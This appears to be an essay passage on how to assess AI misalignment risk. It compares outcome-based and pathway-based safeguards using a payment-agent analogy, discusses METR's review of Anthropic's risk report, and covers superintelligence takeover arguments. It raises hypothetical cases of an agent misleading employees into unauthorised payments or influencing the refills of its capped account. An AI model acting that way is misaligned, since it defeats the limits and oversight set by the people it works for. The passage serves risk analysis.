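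In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. Their best guess is that the risk as of July was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

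Similarly, somebody might agree that a bridge is safe because only bicycles use it, but distrust the engineer's calculation of how much weight it can hold. That person would not want the first lorry to cross on the basis of that calculation.

METR's review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

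METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's agreement with Anthropic had also rested partly on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August 2026 reports. Limited ability is an excellent safeguard while it lasts because it protects against every route to harm, but AI companies are spending enormous sums to make their models more capable.

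### Preparing for surprises

The best argument for starting from outcomes is that the resulting safeguards can work even when nobody foresaw the cause. The firm's cap would limit the loss from a kind of fraud nobody had yet invented. Analysing a few harms can also take less work than describing everything that might go wrong. Engineers who studied the Minuteman nuclear missile drew only three fault trees, one for each undesired event, such as the accidental ignition of a motor. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, those three gave a complete overview of a very complicated system.

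Starting from outcomes matters more when someone chooses the route. Valves and network connections fail by accident, but a fraudster looks for the failure that the engineers overlooked. A fraudster who can tell which frauds would work is like the knowledgeable agent with fifty options. If 40 independent frauds each have a 10 percent chance of working, at least one will work about 98.5 percent of the time, and closing 15 of them lowers that only to about 93 percent. This removes about a twentieth of the risk, compared with about a third when the same number of routes were closed and the causes were accidents.

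Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they titled a chapter *We'd Lose*, after the outcome they predict rather than any way it might happen.

### Deciding where to act

A firm that knows only that it must avoid losing money cannot tell what to change. If it has identified a pathway to the loss, such as a payment tool that retries an order without checking whether the first attempt went through, a programmer can add the check in an afternoon.

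Pathways also make it easier to compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. If the agent makes about six duplicate payments a year, averaging $2,000 each, the firm loses $12,000. A detector that costs $3,000 a year and catches 90 percent of duplicates saves $7,800 after its own cost. The firm can also easily estimate how much work the cap would add. If it receives 30 invoices a year for more than $10,000, and an employee needs 20 minutes to approve each one, the cap adds ten hours of work a year. The cap's benefit is harder to estimate, because it mainly protects against routes that nobody has listed, and nobody has counted how often those occur.

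Detailed knowledge of causes can save a lot of money when failure records are good. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic events in a fault tree contribute significantly to the probability of the harm. By moving resources away from the rest, engineers have cut the burden by as much as 40 percent in some applications without making the harm more likely. They could do this because valves and pumps have failure records. Developers have no such records for the ways an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so a precise cost estimate for that threat would be mostly guesswork.

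A claim about a pathway is also easier to disprove. If a supplier promises that its software will catch 90 percent of repeated invoices, the firm can run 1,000 of them through it and count how many it catches. A claim that the overall risk is low is much harder to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) criticises AI companies for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so she doubts that outside auditors yet have well-defined claims to audit.

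Analysts can therefore correct a wrong pathway model faster than a wrong outcome model, but only for the pathways it contains. For example, a thousand successful tests of the duplicate detector provide no evidence about forged invoices.

### When "some route will exist" seems to justify anything

Someone who starts from outcomes can always say that another route may exist. If the firm caps the agent's spending, a cautious manager points out that the agent might mislead an employee into paying from a different account. If the firm then stops the agent from contacting employees, the manager thinks of another route. Each route is possible, so the firm has never done enough unless it switches the agent off.

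This reasoning supports fewer precautions than it seems to. If there are many routes that nobody has found, closing one of them does little good, because the others remain open. The manager's argument is therefore a poor reason for adding a 16th narrow safeguard to 15 others, but a much better one for adding a safeguard at a bottleneck that many routes share.

A bottleneck can also let the firm stop searching for every way the agent could go wrong. Suppose the firm moves the agent's payments to a separate account that holds $10,000, has no overdraft, and can be refilled only by an employee. Even if the manager is right that there are dozens of undiscovered ways for the agent to go wrong, none of them can take more than $10,000 from that account before someone refills it. The firm can then compare this loss with what the agent saves in wages. It still has to answer one specific question, which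 is whether the agent could influence the refills.

Planners can ask for the same reasoning about advanced AI. If someone proposes a precaution because some route to catastrophe will exist, planners should ask which condition the precaution removes, whether every serious route needs that condition, and whether the AI could restore it. Limiting an AI's overall capabilities meets this standard as long as the limit holds and people can measure it.

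In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares identify another bottleneck. Every route to the outcome they predict requires somebody to build a superintelligence, and they want governments to agree that nobody will. This proposal does not depend on guessing which route the AI would take, so it avoids the weakness of narrow precautions. But it would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do, and governments would have to keep enforcing the agreement as cheaper training methods made it easier to break.

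To decide whether acting is worthwhile, planners also need to know how likely the catastrophe is if nobody acts, and they can't infer that from the existence of many routes to it. A bank can lose its customers' money in many ways, but most banks keep it safe for decades, partly because few of the people who could take it want to.
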